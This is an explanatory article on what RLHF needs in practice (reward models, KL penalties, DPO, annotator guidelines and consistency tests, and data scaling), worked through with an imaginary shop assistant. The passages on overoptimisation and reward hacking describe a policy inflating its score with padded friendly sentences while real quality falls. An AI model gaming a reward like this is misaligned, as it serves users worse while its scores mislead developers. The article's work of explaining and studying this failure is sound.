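# What RLHF needs to work in practice: enough comparisons, a training system, and a stable standard of quality

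## How RLHF works and what it depends on

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model using people's judgments of its output. People read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict those choices, and training then adjusts the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. The method suits goals that people recognise more easily than they can define, such as a clear explanation or a helpful tone. Researchers developed its present form in 2017 using simulated robots and Atari games, and it became a standard step in building chatbots after OpenAI used it for InstructGPT and ChatGPT in 2022.

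RLHF needs enough human choices to learn from, and a computing system that can generate answers, score them, train on the scores and deploy the new model. The standard of quality, meaning the definition of "better" that people apply when they choose, must also stay stable long enough for a model to learn it.

An imaginary team at an online kitchen equipment shop wants an assistant that answers customers' questions. It starts from a language model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The model has already gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned to imitate good answers that staff wrote to typical questions. It can hold a conversation, but it is wordy and often tells customers to contact customer support, even though they have just done so.

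### One prompt through the pipeline

A customer writes that their new kettle arrived with a cracked lid and asks whether they can still return it, since they have thrown away the box. The team has the assistant write two answers. Answer A explains that customers can return damaged goods within 30 days without the box, and links to a return label. Answer B contains three sentences of apology, quotes the whole returns policy and suggests contacting customer support.

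An annotator, the person who judges such pairs, picks A. This produces one comparison, which consists of the prompt, the two answers, and a record of which one the annotator chose. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, that the chosen answer only has to be better than the other one shown, so answer A may have the deadline wrong and still be chosen.

The team then trains a reward model on many such comparisons. This is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of an answer into a single number, the score r. To get from scores to choices, most teams use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired contests:

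P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.8 and answer B a score of 0.6, the difference is 1.2, and the predicted probability that an annotator picks A is about 0.77, compared with 0.5 if the scores were equal.

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the predictions fit the recorded choices. For each comparison the loss is

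−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

With the scores above, the loss is 0.26 if the annotator picked A and 1.46 if the annotator picked B. Training pushes on the score difference with a strength equal to the probability that the reward model gave to the response the annotator did not pick, which is 0.23 in the first case and 0.77 in the second. Choices that the reward model gave a low probability therefore move the scores most, whether they are informative or careless.

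The formula uses only the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt. A score of 1.8 therefore means nothing by itself, and the team can't use the scores to decide whether the kettle answer is better than an answer about delivery times. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that adding to every score an amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. The formula also assumes that each answer has the same score for everyone. This assumption fails when groups of customers want different things (see "When people or tasks call for different answers").

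In the last step the assistant becomes the policy, the model that training pushes towards higher scores. No annotator takes part. The policy writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of the answers that scored well. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, used an algorithm named proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for this, and their sequence of fine-tuning, reward model and reinforcement learning is still the textbook recipe. The policy is after the largest value of

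E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average score over prompts x and the answers y that the policy π generates. The second is a penalty for drifting from the starting model π₀. KL divergence measures this drift as the average of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) over the policy's answers. The team sets β, the weight of the penalty.

Suppose the policy produces a new answer to the kettle question that scores 2.5, and that the answer's log-probability is 12 higher under the policy than under the starting model. With β at 0.05, the penalty is 0.6 and the answer is worth 1.9. With β at 0.2, the penalty is 2.4 and the answer is worth only 0.1, so training gives the policy little push to move that far from the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from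 collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

### When the score and the quality part company

The reward model is an imperfect substitute for the annotators. Overoptimisation means training so hard against it that its score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treat this as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write that researchers had often seen the effect but had not measured it carefully, because human comparisons are so expensive.

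Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not want. Suppose the kettle shop's annotators tend to choose answers that open with a friendly sentence, because those answers are often better in other ways too. The reward model learns to score friendly sentences higher, so the policy starts writing three per answer. Its score rises, but customers have to scroll further to find the return label.

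Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy gets better at earning the score on both old and new prompts, but the score only approximates the goal. Adding more prompts in the last step will therefore not fix overoptimisation.

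The KL penalty helps less than one might hope. Gao and colleagues used a large fixed model, the gold reward model, in place of human judgment so that they could track "real" quality throughout training. A stronger penalty had much the same effect as stopping training earlier. The policy changed less, but its quality was no better for a given amount of change. They add that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

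A better remedy is to fix the reward model where it is weak, which requires new comparisons. The first batch covers answers from the starting model, but as training continues, the policy produces kinds of answers that no annotator has seen. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the main danger is that a reward model can be accurate on its own comparisons and still be open to exploitation outside them. Collecting comparisons on the policy's newer answers and retraining the reward model on them narrows the gap between the answers it was trained on and the ones it now has to score.

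On-policy data are comparisons or rewards that come from answers by the current version of the policy. In reinforcement learning, the term strictly requires the data for each update to come from the latest weights. Lambert notes that people use it more loosely for comparisons, where answers from the current family of models are enough. Practice can be even looser. Ouyang and colleagues describe collecting comparisons on the best current policy as a loop that can run continuously, but most of their own comparisons came from the supervised models that preceded reinforcement learning.

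### Training without a separate reward model

The team could skip the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues proposed, rests on the fact that the KL-penalised objective has an exact solution. The best policy takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and rescales so that everything adds up to one. Read backwards, this means that the ratio of the two models' probabilities reveals the reward, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when two answers to the same prompt meet. So DPO puts that ratio into the Bradley-Terry formula where the score used to be, and the loss for the kettle comparison becomes

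−log σ(β · [log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B))])

The team can minimise this directly on its stored comparisons, using ordinary supervised training tools. It doesn't need to generate or score answers during training.

DPO relaxes the demands on the computing system, but it still needs enough comparisons and a stable standard of quality. The match between data and model arguably matters more with DPO. The basic procedure samples the answers in each pair from the starting model. When the pairs come from elsewhere, Rafailov and colleagues advise first fine-tuning the starting model on the preferred answers. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) explains that DPO fits only the pairs it has, so it performs worse when they cover a narrow range or differ from what the model now writes. Online versions of DPO generate new answers during training, which brings back much of the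 machinery that DPO removed.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that DPO also needs a decent starting model. With the earlier score difference of 1.2 and β at 0.5, the exact solution shifts the odds towards A by a factor of e^2.4, about 11. If the starting model was 100 times as likely to write B as A, the ideal policy would still favour B by about 9 to 1. The DPO loss falls as soon as the odds begin to move, so training can appear to be working while the assistant goes on producing the answer that people rejected. Yang and colleagues count this against the claim that DPO and RLHF are equivalent. But their formula gives the same 9 to 1 for RLHF's optimum, which suggests that the team should worry about its starting model whichever method it picks.

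### How the preconditions depend on one another

The preconditions for RLHF are not fully independent, so a team can't simply treat buying comparisons, renting computers and writing guidelines as separate items on a checklist.

A count of comparisons is meaningful only if they were all judged by the same standard. If the shop collects 5,000 comparisons under a rule that damaged goods earn a refund, then decides that the assistant should offer a replacement first and collects 5,000 more, it does not have 10,000 comparisons for either rule. Where a refund answer is compared with a replacement answer, half the data favours each, so the reward model minimises its loss by giving both the same score. The same thing happens without a policy change when annotators interpret the guidelines in two different ways. The team therefore has to settle the standard before it can work out how many comparisons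 are enough (the subject of "How many comparisons a reward model needs").

The training system has to use comparisons quickly, while they still describe the current model. Annotators judge answers from one checkpoint, a saved version of the weights. If the team trains on earlier batches before using the annotators' choices, those choices describe an outdated model. Lambert warns that data which cannot go straight into a working pipeline often becomes stale and goes to waste. So the system has to be ready before the annotators start, although a team on a tight budget may well want to buy the data first and do the engineering later.

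Collection and training also need to move faster than the standard changes. If the shop revises its returns policy every three months, and one round of collection and training takes four, the policy the assistant learns will always have lapsed by the time training finishes. Shorter rounds solve this, but every round needs new comparisons.

### RLHF in 2026

In early 2023, RLHF received most of the attention given to post-training, the work done on a language model after its initial training on general text. Lambert now describes it as one component among several. It remains the main method for style and for preferences that are hard to put into numbers, but much of the new work and a growing share of the computing power go into reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This method needs no reward model or annotator because a program checks the answer, for instance by comparing a sum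 with the known result or running tests on code. The reward is typically 1 or 0.

Developers often use the two methods in the same pipeline. The last stage of training for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 used both checkable problems and reward models for general preferences. Some 2026 recipes, including those for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4, train a set of specialist models and then use them to train a single final model. The final model generates answers, the specialists score them token by token, and the final model learns from those scores.

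AI feedback, meaning comparisons or scores that a model produces instead of a person, has replaced much of the annotators' work because it is so much cheaper. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which shares its title with Lambert's book, describes this as replacing the probability that a person prefers a given response with the probability that an AI judge does. The rest of the pipeline can stay the same. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human comparisons are noisy but have little bias, while AI comparisons have little noise but more bias. Collecting many comparisons averages out noise but not a consistent bias. He advises newcomers to begin with AI feedback and expects larger operations to bring back human annotators.

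Rubrics fall between the two. A rubric is a list of criteria for a particular prompt, which an AI judge marks one by one. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubrics most useful where an answer can earn partial credit or where no outside check exists, and accepts that verifiable rewards are better for mathematics and code. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rubrics as strongly dependent on the quality of the judge.

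The kettle shop could use all of these methods. A program can check that the return link opens and that the number of days matches the policy. An AI judge can check whether the answer names a next step. Human comparisons are still needed for the qualities nobody has managed to write down, such as how much apology a customer with a broken kettle wants to read. Even so, the program has to be given the current returns policy, and the judge needs criteria that someone at the shop has agreed on.

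## Defining "better" and testing whether annotators can apply it

The kitchen shop first writes down what makes one answer better than another and ranks those criteria for cases where they conflict. A few annotators then apply them to a pilot set of comparisons, and the team measures how consistent their choices are. If consistency is low, the team revises the guidelines and runs another pilot. Each pilot should be small, because comparisons made under guidelines that later change may be useless for training.

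### Writing and ranking the criteria

Suppose the team's first guideline is a single line:

> Choose the answer that is more helpful to the customer.

Nobody would object to this, but annotators will read it differently. For the kettle with the cracked lid, one annotator takes "helpful" to mean a quick route to a refund. Another wants the returns policy explained in full, and a third wants the customer to feel that somebody cares. A repaired version settles the points on which they would split:

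> Read the current returns policy. Then compare the two answers on these points, in order, and choose the better one on the first point where they clearly differ.
>
> 1. Accuracy: an answer that gets the policy, a price or a deadline wrong loses to one that gets them right.
> 2. Next step: the customer can act on the answer straight away. Sending them to customer support counts against an answer, unless the policy requires a member of staff.
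> 3. Coverage: the answer deals with everything the customer asked.
> 4. Length: the answer contains nothing the customer doesn't need. Long quotations from the policy count as padding.
> 5. Tone: the answer is polite, with one short apology if the shop is at fault.
>
> If the answers don't clearly differ on any point, mark "no clear difference".

Under these rules, a stiff answer with the right deadline ranks above a charming one with the wrong deadline. The team should add worked examples like this one, since the word "clearly" still leaves room for judgment.

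Annotators can also handle conflicts between criteria without a strict order. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gave its annotators six criteria for a good summary: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style. Annotators were told to give more weight to the criteria near the top, but they had no fixed rule for trading one against another and were expected to learn this through practice and feedback. A strict order is easier to apply consistently, but it can let a trivial slip in accuracy outweigh a missing return link.

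Criteria can be too narrow as well as too vague. In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built a test set for reward models by having three PhD students write criteria and then judge pairs of outputs by them. They threw out 23% of the samples because the criteria were too vague or too specific, and a further 15% because the students disagreed about which output was better. For the shop, "gives a good answer" would be too vague, and "mentions the lid in the first sentence" would be too specific.

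When a question has a right answer, specialists can settle the criteria before anyone compares answers. For *LegalRewardBench*, a 2026 test set of legal questions, annotators with legal training first wrote a rubric from a reference answer and the requirements of the task. A program or a model then scored the answers, and an annotator checked each resulting preference against the rubric. The set includes only pairs on which the annotator and the automatic score agreed. The shop could do the same for questions about deadlines and refunds.

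Vague criteria also harm the reward model in a way that is hard to detect later. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that, in early experiments, reward models trained on conflicting preferences tended to learn irrelevant features such as text formatting. Even with structured guidelines, its trained annotators repeatedly encountered pairs they could not confidently judge, which is a good reason to offer "no clear difference" as an option instead of forcing a choice.

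### How OpenAI's annotators came to reward copying

In an early OpenAI project, annotators and researchers had different ideas of quality. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a language model to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. For each task, they used up to 60,000 human judgments, in each of which an annotator chose the best of four summaries. The trained model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, but annotators preferred its output to human-written summaries 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news.

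The guidelines partly explain why annotators preferred copied text. Ziegler and colleagues had told them to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, which is an easy way to be accurate. The researchers checked 30 of the copying model's summaries from each task and found that 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained only on human-written summaries.

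The researchers doubted that this explained the preference over human-written summaries. They suspected that some annotators mainly checked for copied text, because this is a quick way to confirm that a summary is accurate. They described the result as a mismatch between the quality they wanted and the quality annotators actually judged.

Their agreement rates fit this account. On Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with one another 61% of the time and with annotators 38% of the time, while annotators agreed with one another 46% of the time. Random choice among four summaries would give 25%. Annotators who share a standard that differs from the researchers' would produce this pattern, although the gap between 46% and 38% is small enough to be chance. (These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 46% for agreement between researchers and annotators.)

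The quality checks were unlikely to catch a shared misunderstanding. Scale AI, the company that supplied the annotators, tested its freelancers on questions where several trusted annotators had already agreed on the answer. A freelancer who took the same shortcut as the trusted annotators would have passed.

Stiennon and colleagues, a team that overlapped with the first, changed how they trained and supervised annotators. They first made many comparisons themselves, then hired a few annotators and discussed disagreements with them before drafting guidelines for a larger group. New annotators went through paid training, where they sometimes learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Only those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough stayed on.

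During the main collection, annotators wrote what they understood from each summary before they saw the original post, which exposed ambiguities they would have missed if they had read the post first. Between 10% and 20% of each annotator's tasks came from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare annotators' choices. The researchers also answered questions in a chat room, held office hours and dismissed the weakest performers.

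On a subset of comparisons, annotators now agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% (±4 points) of the time. This difference is too small to show that annotators had become better judges than the researchers.

The new percentages are not directly comparable with the old ones, since a random choice between two summaries agrees half the time. A rough correction rescales agreement so that chance becomes 0 and perfect agreement becomes 1:

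(agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

On this scale, agreement among researchers was 0.48 in the first project and 0.46 in the second, while agreement between annotators and researchers rose from 0.17 to 0.54. The task had apparently not become easier for the researchers, but the annotators had moved much closer to the researchers' standard. The second team also collected comparisons in large batches instead of during training, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from better guidelines rather than closer supervision or a slower pace.

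Annotators sometimes have good reasons for a surprising preference. After finding that annotators preferred the first three sentences of a news article to its reference summary, Stiennon and colleagues read a sample of 143 judgments. In the 20 cases where the annotator strongly preferred the opening sentences, 13 of the reference summaries left out a key point and 10 added information that was not in the article. The researchers concluded that the annotators' choices were reasonable and the reference summaries were at fault.

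### Measuring consistency in a pilot

The shop can build four tests into its pilot:

| Test | What happens | What a poor result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Two annotators judge the same comparison | Unclear guidelines, a close call, or different values |
| Repeat | One annotator judges the same comparison again some days later | Guessing, carelessness, or no settled view |
| Rewording | One annotator judges the same content in different words | A choice that depends on phrasing |
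| Order | One annotator sees the same two answers with their positions swapped | A habit of favouring one position, or not reading both answers |

The agreement rate depends heavily on which answers the team pairs up. Stiennon and colleagues saw rates from about 65%, for their least proficient annotators on the hardest comparisons, to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. The shop can't improve its guidelines by choosing easier pairs, only its score. Each pilot should therefore have the same mix of easy and hard comparisons, and that mix should resemble the training data. (Disagreement also limits how accurate a reward model can appear; see "Testing a reward model before training against it".)

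The team should record agreement before annotators discuss their choices. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) had three annotators with PhDs rank research reports, and they agreed 63% of the time before discussion and about 85% after. Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Discussion is a good way to find a missing rule, but most comparisons in the main collection will have one annotator and no discussion, so agreement before discussion is the better guide to the quality of that data.

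For repeat consistency, suppose ten annotators each judge 100 comparisons and come back a few days later to judge 20 of them again, with their earlier choices hidden. This gives 200 repeated comparisons. If the second choice matches the first in 160 of them, repeat consistency is 80%, and the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) ≈ 0.055

The true figure is probably between 74.5% and 85.5%, though the range should be somewhat wider because 20 choices by the same person are not fully independent. Halving the margin of error would take 800 repeats.

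To interpret the 80% repeat consistency, suppose an annotator judges the same comparison twice, making their usual choice with probability p each time, and that slips are independent. The two choices match if both are usual or both are slips, so repeat consistency is p² + (1 − p)². Setting this to 0.8 gives a p of about 0.89, which means that roughly one choice in nine goes against the annotator's usual view.

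The margin matters most when the team compares two versions of its guidelines. With 200 repeats in each pilot, a gain of less than about 8 points could be luck. For a single annotator with 20 repeats, the margin around 80% is about 17.5 points. Twenty repeats are enough to spot someone choosing at random, who would match 16 or more times in fewer than one case in 100, but not enough to rank the other annotators. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a study of how robots should behave around people, gives more weight to participants whose repeated judgments are more stable. If the shop did this after such a small pilot, the weights would partly reflect luck.

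Real repeat rates can be lower than 80%. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to their own ChatGPT questions, with one answer in each pair written with access to personal details about them and the other without. Ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again after three days and preferred the same answer in 51 (68%). In the simple model above, this means one choice in five went against the person's usual view.

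Participants were more consistent when they had first called an answer "much better" (34 of 46, or 74%) than when they had called it "slightly better" (17 of 29, or 59%). With so few comparisons, this difference could be chance, and the margin of error on the overall 68% is more than 10 points. Participants were judging by personal taste, without a written standard, so the shop's annotators may be more consistent.

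Recording the strength of each preference still takes little effort and is useful. The memory study tested its reward model only on the "much better" judgments. Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence choices helped training less than confident ones, but that including them was better than leaving them out.

### Do annotators have a preference to report?

An annotator can fail a repeat test by making a mistake or by having no view to report. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that RLHF has the same problem, and that researchers have worked on combining annotators' judgments without first checking that those judgments reflect preferences.

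Ghafouri and colleagues reanalysed two datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' replies on a 100-point scale. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100 (maximum harm). Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of similar items that the same person had scored, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more. By this definition, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

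These counts probably overstate the problem. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had identical replies, so some of the scores may have differed because the replies did. In PluriHarms, the 673 pairs of scores came from seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that the prompts in four of those seven pairs differed in harmfulness.

The cleanest evidence is a set of 44 PRISM cases in which the same person scored the same reply to the same prompt from the same model, with scores at least 15 points apart. The researchers sorted these into four types:

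- In 25 cases they saw a non-attitude, meaning that the person had no real view but gave a score because the task required one. One person scored an ordinary reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
- In 14 cases they saw a constructed preference, which a person forms on the spot from whatever comes to mind. One person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The reply could seem balanced or evasive.
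- In 4 cases they saw a measurement artefact, such as confusion about the task. One person gave 47 and 1 to a reply that merely repeated the user's question.
- In 1 case they saw a genuine preference that had not yet settled. The person gave 63 and 85 to a reply that agreed with a political statement.

The 44 cases can't show how common each type is, since the researchers picked them for being inconsistent. The researchers also relied on their own view of whether anyone could have a preference about the content when they sorted the cases, so it's unsurprising that they classed every inconsistent score on a greeting as a non-attitude.

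Rewording also had a large effect. In three of the seven PluriHarms pairs, the researchers considered the two prompts to be the same request in different words. In 17% of cases, a person's two scores for such a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that noise in annotators' ratings averages out over many judgments only if the errors have no consistent direction. For each PluriHarms annotator, they compared how much ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, with how much they varied within random groups of that person's ratings. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half, which suggests that the errors lean towards leniency.

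The researchers then simulated a panel of five annotators who decide by majority whether a prompt is harmful. Their main finding is that removing inconsistent annotators flips the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. But in the appendix, 17 of the 150 prompts (about 11%) flip when the panel contains only consistent annotators, and 11 flip when it contains only inconsistent ones. The published figure may combine the two counts, which add up to about 19% of prompts. If so, removing inconsistent annotators flips only about 11%.

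The measure behind this result is also weaker than a repeat test. No annotator in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, and Li and colleagues chose prompts to range from harmless to clearly harmful, with most in between. An annotator who carefully separates mild from serious prompts within a theme could therefore look inconsistent.

Some researchers would handle inconsistency with a more detailed statistical model of noise, but Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the four types need different treatment. For example, a team should exclude non-attitudes but fix the task when it finds artefacts. They reject inattention as a full explanation because inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks. In response to the objection that testing costs too much, they suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. They accept that nobody yet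 knows how common these problems are in other datasets or how much they affect finished models.

They did not test whether filtering out inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model. In the closest evidence from the OpenAI work, Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out annotators with poor agreement rates did not help. This doesn't settle the question, because low agreement is not the same as low consistency when an annotator repeats a comparison.

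It is also unclear how well the results apply to comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues used scores from both datasets, and a person may score an answer 60 one day and 80 the next while always preferring it to the alternative. Ziegler and colleagues chose comparisons partly because people struggled to give consistent numerical scores. The shop should treat the findings as a reason to run repeat tests, not as an estimate of its own error rate. It can also leave greetings and thank-yous out of its comparisons, since annotators are unlikely to have real preferences about them.

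### When an annotator is consistent but means something else

An annotator can pass every consistency test while applying the wrong standard. Suppose Maria, one of the shop's annotators, reads "helpful" as "reassuring". She chooses the warmer answer today and again next week. She still chooses it when the team swaps the order of the two answers or rewords the customer's question. She does very well on the repeat, order and rewording tests because they only compare her choices with each other.

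The agreement rate measures how often Maria's choices match other annotators' choices, but it can't identify why they differ. She will often disagree with the others if they read "helpful" as "quick to act on", or if she shares their definition but makes more mistakes. If most annotators read the word as she does, agreement will be high and the team won't see a problem. Comparing annotators' choices with the team's own would reveal the difference, but not the reason for it.

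The reason matters because better guidelines can fix a misunderstanding, but not a lasting difference in what people want (see "When people or tasks call for different answers"). Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 annotators about how they interpret the criteria, and using statistical tests to find items that different groups answer differently. They reserve these methods for high-stakes projects and research datasets because the methods can raise the cost of annotation by half or more.

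The shop can start with a cheaper test, using pairs of answers where the better one depends on what "helpful" means. For example, one answer gives the return link in a single blunt sentence, another is sympathetic but leaves out the link, and a third quotes the whole policy. The team can pair each answer with the other two. If annotators compare the pairs in about ten such sets and write a line explaining each choice, the results should show who values speed, warmth or completeness.

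Ziegler and colleagues suggest changing the task so that annotators describe what is wrong with each summary instead of choosing the best one. Two people may disagree about which fault is worse and still agree that both faults are real. At the shop, Maria might write "sounds cold" beside an answer that everyone else chose. The team can then decide whether coldness should count for more than the guidelines allow, or whether Maria needs to see the ranking again. It makes the change and tests it in the next pilot, using new comparisons so that annotators can't just remember the right answers.

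## How many comparisons a reward model needs

The number of comparisons a reward model needs varies by task. In one experiment, reward models learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A team at OpenAI used about 65,000 just for summarising Reddit posts, and reward models for general assistants have used from a few thousand to 26 million. The number the kitchen shop needs depends on how varied its customers' questions are, how consistently its annotators choose, which model the shop turns into a reward model, and how hard it plans to train against the scores. In most of the studies, each further gain of the same size required multiplying the amount of data rather than adding a fixed amount.

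### A threshold near 2,000 comparisons

In 2022, Gao and colleagues studied how the number of comparisons affects a reward model. They used a fixed "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from the InstructGPT project, in place of human judgment. It scored 100,000 pairs of answers, and they recorded the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the winner. They kept back 10% of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then either selected answers that these models scored highly or trained a language model to produce such answers, and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

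Reward models of every size did barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. With more data than that, they all improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

One possible explanation was that a small dataset gives a model too few training steps. Gao and colleagues tested this by training on the same data several times. A reward model that gives each answer a 50% chance of being preferred has a loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686, and four passes brought it to 0.684. One pass over 8,000 comparisons, which takes as many training steps as four passes over 2,000, brought it to 0.655. The extra passes did not improve the final answers, as scored by the gold reward model, so the shop can't make up for a small dataset by repeating it.

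Larger reward models did not need noticeably less data to get past the threshold, which is surprising because more capable models usually need fewer examples. Gao and colleagues warn that this result contradicts some of OpenAI's other internal findings and may be a quirk of their setup. They also used models from the GPT-3 family, which dates from 2020. The 2,000 figure is therefore a good reason to distrust very small datasets, but it is not a minimum for a team starting from a 2026 model.

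More data also reduced overoptimisation. In best-of-N sampling, the team generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Real quality then followed the curve

R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, α measures how fast quality rises at first, and β measures how quickly errors in the scores reduce the gain. Quality peaks at d = α/2β, where it reaches α²/4β. If better data halved β without changing α, the peak would be twice as high, and the KL divergence at the peak would be four times as large. Larger datasets led to better answers, but Gao and colleagues found no simple rule relating α and β to the number of comparisons.

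They also used their results to estimate the value of collecting comparisons in rounds. For reinforcement learning, the curve is d(α − β log d). Dividing the same total movement d into k rounds, each with a fresh reward model, would add βd log k to the final quality. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, so each reward model has to be as good as the single one it replaces. A team that split 40,000 comparisons into four equal batches and trained each reward model on only one batch would not meet that assumption, because a model trained on all 40,000 would be better.

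### Why each gain needs so much more data

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give a rule for the number of comparisons, M. They repeated the gold reward model design on a larger scale, using 1,000 questions from LMArena, a public site where people compare chatbots. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote 600 answers to each question, which they paired into 300 comparisons. A 70-billion-parameter reward model picked the winner of each pair. The researchers then trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons.

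Each reward model was tested with best-of-N sampling on 128 new questions, with N up to 8,192. The largest average gain in gold score at any value of N grew roughly as the square root of log M.

The theory behind the result treats post-training as a search for good answers. Suppose the true quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. They carry no information about any other answer, so picking one of those is no better than picking at random. At best, the team finds the highest-quality answer among the 2M, or rather among the fraction p of them that suit the customer's question. The best of n draws from a bell curve lies, on average, no more than σ√(2 log n) above the mean. This leads to a limit set by the data:

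gain ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM))

The permitted KL divergence, K, sets another limit. Keeping the best of n answers moves the policy by about log n − 1, so a policy with a budget of K can search through a number of answers that grows roughly as e^K. The best of e^K answers lies about σ√(2K) above the mean, and Aouad and colleagues prove that no policy can do better with that budget. The smaller limit decides the outcome:

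gain ≤ σ√(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

They also show that a team can get close to this limit. A team that compares every possible pair among √(2M) answers learns their complete ranking. A policy that picks from the top of that ranking comes within a factor of about √2 of the limit when M and K are large. This still works if the choices are noisy, but it takes more data before the pattern appears.

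The formula shows why K should grow with log M. If K is much smaller than log(pM), training stops before the policy has learned all it can from the comparisons. If K is much larger, the policy searches through more answers than can be distinguished using the comparisons, and it may optimize for errors in the scores. With ten times as many comparisons, K can rise by log 10, or about 2.3.

The shop can use this to decide which way to adjust its KL penalty, but not to choose an exact value, because the right level for K depends on p, which nobody knows. With 20,000 comparisons, log(1 + 2pM) is about 6.0 if p is 1% and 8.3 if p is 10%. Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-N sampling for the same improvement, so a KL budget for one doesn't apply to the other.

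### How well the curve fits, and what it means for a budget

Aouad and colleagues fitted four curves to the results for ten values of the dataset size, M. For the smallest reward model, √log M had an R² (the share of the variation that a curve accounts for) of 0.992, compared with 0.990 for log M, 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. The difference between the top two was not statistically significant. When the researchers added noise to the labels, log M did slightly better than √log M, at 0.954 against 0.951. For the two larger reward models, √log M fit significantly better than log M. The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but it is less certain whether √log M or log M is the better description.

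For planning, it hardly matters which of the slow curves is right. The fitted curve has the form a + b√log M, where b is the slope. Going from 2,000 to 20,000 comparisons adds

b(√log 20,000 − √log 2,000) = b(3.147 − 2.757) ≈ 0.39b

Going from 20,000 to 200,000 comparisons adds about 0.35b. That is slightly less than the gain from 2,000 to 20,000, and it takes 180,000 new comparisons instead of 18,000. Under plain log M, the two gains would be equal. On the fitted curve, a team with 20,000 comparisons gets about 60% of the improvement available between 600 and 300,000, with less than 7% of the data.

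These numbers are hard to apply to the shop for two reasons. First, the researchers increased M by adding questions with 300 comparisons each, so 600 comparisons cover only two questions and 20,000 cover about 67. If the shop collects 20,000 comparisons, they will probably cover thousands of questions. Second, each training update used 600 comparisons, so the smallest dataset allowed one update and the largest allowed 500. Some of the early improvement may therefore come from longer training, although the repeated passes in Gao and colleagues' experiment suggest that new data matters more.

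The researchers didn't train a policy either. They selected from answers a model had already written, or reweighted those answers to imitate the ideal KL-penalised policy, which gave a curve of the same shape.

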